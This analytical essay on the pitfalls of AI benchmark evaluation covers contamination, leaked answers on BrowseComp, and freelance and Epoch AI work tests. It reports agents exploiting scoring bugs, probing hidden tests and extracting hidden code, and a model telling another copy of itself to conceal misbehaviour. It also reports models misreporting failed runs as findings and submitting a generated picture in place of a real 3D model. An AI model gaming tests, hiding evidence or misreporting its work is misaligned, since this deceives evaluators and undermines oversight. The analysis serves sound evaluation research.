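An outsider can't detect this kind of problem from the score and has to rely on what the developer discloses. Anthropic first said in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. It then corrected this because it had also trained on the public test set, and it replaced its chart of public test scores with scores from a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

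Writing tasks after training has ended avoids leaked answers, but a model's stated cut-off may not cover all its training data. Anthropic gives a cut-off of May 2025 for the public web pages used to train Opus 4.6, but none for the material from contractors, other companies and users. A task written after the model's release in February 2026 is therefore safer than one written in the summer of 2025.

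### Answers found during the test

Agents that search the web can find a benchmark's answers there, even if the questions are recent. Anthropic measured how often this happened when Opus 4.6 took BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts online. In March 2026, a month after publishing the scores, Anthropic rechecked the run records with improved detection software and found leaked solutions that the original software had missed.

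| | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended solutions found | 3 | 11 |
| Share of the 1,266 questions | 0.24% | 0.87% |
| Anthropic's remedy | Marked all 3 wrong | Blocked the leaks and ran the questions again; 8 were still right |
| Original score | 83.97% | 86.81% |
| Corrected score | 83.73% | 86.57% |

More agents have more chances to find a leak. If each agent found one on 0.24% of questions and the agents searched independently, at least one of four agents would find a leak on about 0.9% of questions, close to the rate for the multi-agent system. One agent's find can be enough to give the whole system the answer, because the subagent passes it to the orchestrator. But the evidence that teams find more leaks is only moderate. If both systems were equally likely to find them, 14 cases would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time.

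The correction was small because leaks affected only 11 questions, and the multi-agent system still answered eight of them correctly after Anthropic blocked the leaks. Losing the other three lowered its score by 0.24 points. Even if Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have been 85.94%.

Anthropic's remedies for leaked answers were slightly unequal because it let the multi-agent system, but not the single agent, retry its questions. If the single agent had also retried and kept answers at the same rate, about eight in 11, it would have kept two of its three, and the multi-agent system's lead would have been 2.7 points instead of 2.8. Leaks therefore explain almost none of that lead, though the budget or the harness could still explain it.

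Leaks could matter more for larger teams. By the same calculation, 100 agents would find a leaked answer on 21% of questions. This is probably an overestimate, since copies of one model tend to run the same searches and some questions may have no leaked answer. But a developer who reports a gain from 100 agents on a web benchmark should publish the number of leaks found, not just say that it blocked known sites.

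Those numbers are minimums, because detection misses some cases. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Anthropic blocked a list of sites in both the search tool and the page reader. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checked every run record for signs of a leak. People reviewed the records it flagged and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. In February 2026, better software found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

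When testing a team of agents, the evaluator has to log the pages that every agent opens, because a subagent may report a leaked answer without saying where it came from, and the orchestrator's record won't show the leak. In a flat team, one leaked answer on a shared forum can reach every member. The surest way to prevent leaks is to cut off internet access, as ProgramBench does, but that isn't possible in a test of web research.

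### Exploited scoring

METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that led many of Samway and colleagues' programming teams, than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

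METR's estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how it treats these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | Not given |

Each rule can mislead. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30% if the four runs count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. The 30% is too low if the agent could have finished some of the four honestly. The 50% is accurate only if the agent would have done as well in those four runs without cheating as it did in the other six, which is optimistic if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. The 70% measures how often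 it succeeds by any means, including cheating.

Excluding the runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The resulting interval ranges from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

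A better approach is to fix the loophole and run the task again, as Anthropic did with the 11 BrowseComp questions. This takes time, and the agent may find another loophole, but it measures what the agent can do without cheating instead of assuming it.

Exploits can also go far beyond a single task. METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and concluded that the OpenAI agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators scored their test.

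Some models exploit tests far more often than others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the startup Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring 0.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task also influence how often a model cheats, so these rates may not carry over to other tests. But if a benchmark has loopholes, comparing two models on it may partly measure how readily each one exploits the loopholes.

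Best-of-N makes the problem worse because it selects the highest score however the agent got it. If 1% of runs exploit the scoring and receive the maximum score, a set of 100 independent runs will include at least one exploit 63% of the time. Evaluators comparing a team with best-of-N should therefore review the top-scoring runs from both before accepting either score.

Hidden tests are a good defence only if the agents can't reach them, so the final scoring should run on a separate machine after the agents have finished. Reviewing run records can catch what the hidden tests miss. METR had access to Sol's unedited reasoning, and it credits OpenAI with not training against that reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

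Reviewers also need to read the messages that agents in a team send each other. In some of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed to METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer visible problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected cheating is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model has identified the task as a test.

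The model being tested may also help to maintain the test. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug its evaluation software and analyse results under time pressure. The company saw no significant risk in this case but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the system that measures it. As a simple precaution, a person or another developer's model can review any changes to the scoring code.

### Freelance projects

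An agent that scores well on a benchmark without leaked answers or exploits may still do poorly on ordinary work. Benchmarks usually have precise instructions and automatic scoring, while a client may ask for an advertisement or a floor plan and reject one that technically meets the brief.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelance platforms. They include product design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Three people compare its work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent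 succeeds.

Progress on this test has been fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores up to July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the November score.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
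| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, the margin of error for the latest score is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the rise. Leaked answers are also unlikely to explain it. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 projects private, and none of the project descriptions turn up in a search engine. For a few projects, parts of the professional's work are online, so the researchers supply a list of sites to block.

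Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety put each model in its developer's own coding harness and added a tool for operating graphical programs. Agents had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor when they needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The older scores come from other harnesses, so they don't show what the older models could have achieved with the same setup.

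The July systems also paired the worker with a second agent, the critic, which opened the finished files and checked them against the brief. The worker revised the files until the critic approved them or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this improved results but doesn't report scores for the systems without the critic. Because people fixed the two roles in advance, the results can't show whether a model has learned to divide work.

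An evaluator could test that by running the same trained model on these projects with and without subagents, on equal budgets. At automation rates near 40%, the margin of error for the difference would be about 9 percentage points, or less if the evaluator compared the systems project by project. Grading would be the main expense. If three people each spend an average of 11.4 minutes on each of 240 projects, grading one system takes about 137 hours. Grading all four systems in the factorial experiment of training and subagents would take about 547 hours.

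### How far to trust the graders

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but in tests where nearly all the work failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. The same level of agreement would be much stronger evidence of reliable grading at today's acceptance rates, where random graders would agree only about half the time. Graders can easily miss some flaws when they have 11 minutes to review a project that took a professional several days. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

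Replacing the human graders with a model made the scores much worse. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files in real applications, and adjusted it to match the human graders' acceptance rate for four earlier models. It then tested the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models (used to adjust the judge) | 3.3% | About 3% |
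| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked models in nearly the right order, so it could help an evaluator choose between versions of a system during development. But its scores would be poor evidence of how much work the system can do. An evaluator who used it on both generations would have reported a fivefold or sixfold improvement when people saw roughly a twofold one.

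One architecture project shows how the judge could go wrong. GPT-5.5 was supposed to submit a picture of its 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, but it submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D model itself was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are still weak at operating 3D software. The same weakness would affect a critic or an orchestrator that has to check a subagent's work.

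Time horizons don't seem to carry over from software to other work. On these projects, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the professional's working time increased. A model may fail to transcribe music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet finish hours' worth of a person's illustration or coding in minutes. The July models succeeded on only 15 to 38 projects each, too few to establish exactly how success varies with working time. Even so, a week-long horizon on software tasks is little reason to expect success on freelance work that takes a professional a week.

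The index by Mazeika and colleagues leaves out projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see the result, as well as types of work that graders couldn't easily view, such as server software. So a system with a 100% automation rate could still be bad at asking a client to clarify a brief.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Its graders know what the result is for and apply the same standard they use for employees. A model's score is the share of checklist items its work satisfies, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

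In the November 2026 round, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capabilities. This gap is evidence that models with similar benchmark results can differ greatly in usefulness, at least for this one organisation.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in the October round, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models may have satisfied the easier items. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Most of the experiment may have been sound, but a reader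 who trusted the conclusion would have learned something false. An orchestrator that misread its subagents' failures in this way could likewise draw a wrong conclusion from good work.

The test's main weakness is its size. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The margin of error for the 17-point gap depends on how much the gap varies from task to task. A standard deviation of 20 points would give a margin of about 13 points, so the lead would probably be real, but a standard deviation of 30 would give a margin of about 20, and the two models could be equally good.

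Epoch's choice of tasks also affects its headline result, that no model passed any task. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it keeps the test difficult but makes the headline result less informative. Counting removed tasks as passes would better show how much of Epoch's work models can do.

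The two models rank in the opposite order on another test of professional work, Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the estimated cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had taken over. Comparing the models on the 113 shared tasks would remove this difference. The two tests would still contain different work, and OpenAI, unlike Epoch, has an interest in the result because it is reporting on its own model.

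The choice between the two models may therefore depend on the type of work. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgement or picking up a style from examples. Subagents could widen that difference, since clearly defined work is easier to delegate and check. To test whether a trained orchestrator helps on real work, an evaluator should score the two kinds of task separately and not tell the graders which results came from a team. They also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so the orchestrator shouldn't grade the results.
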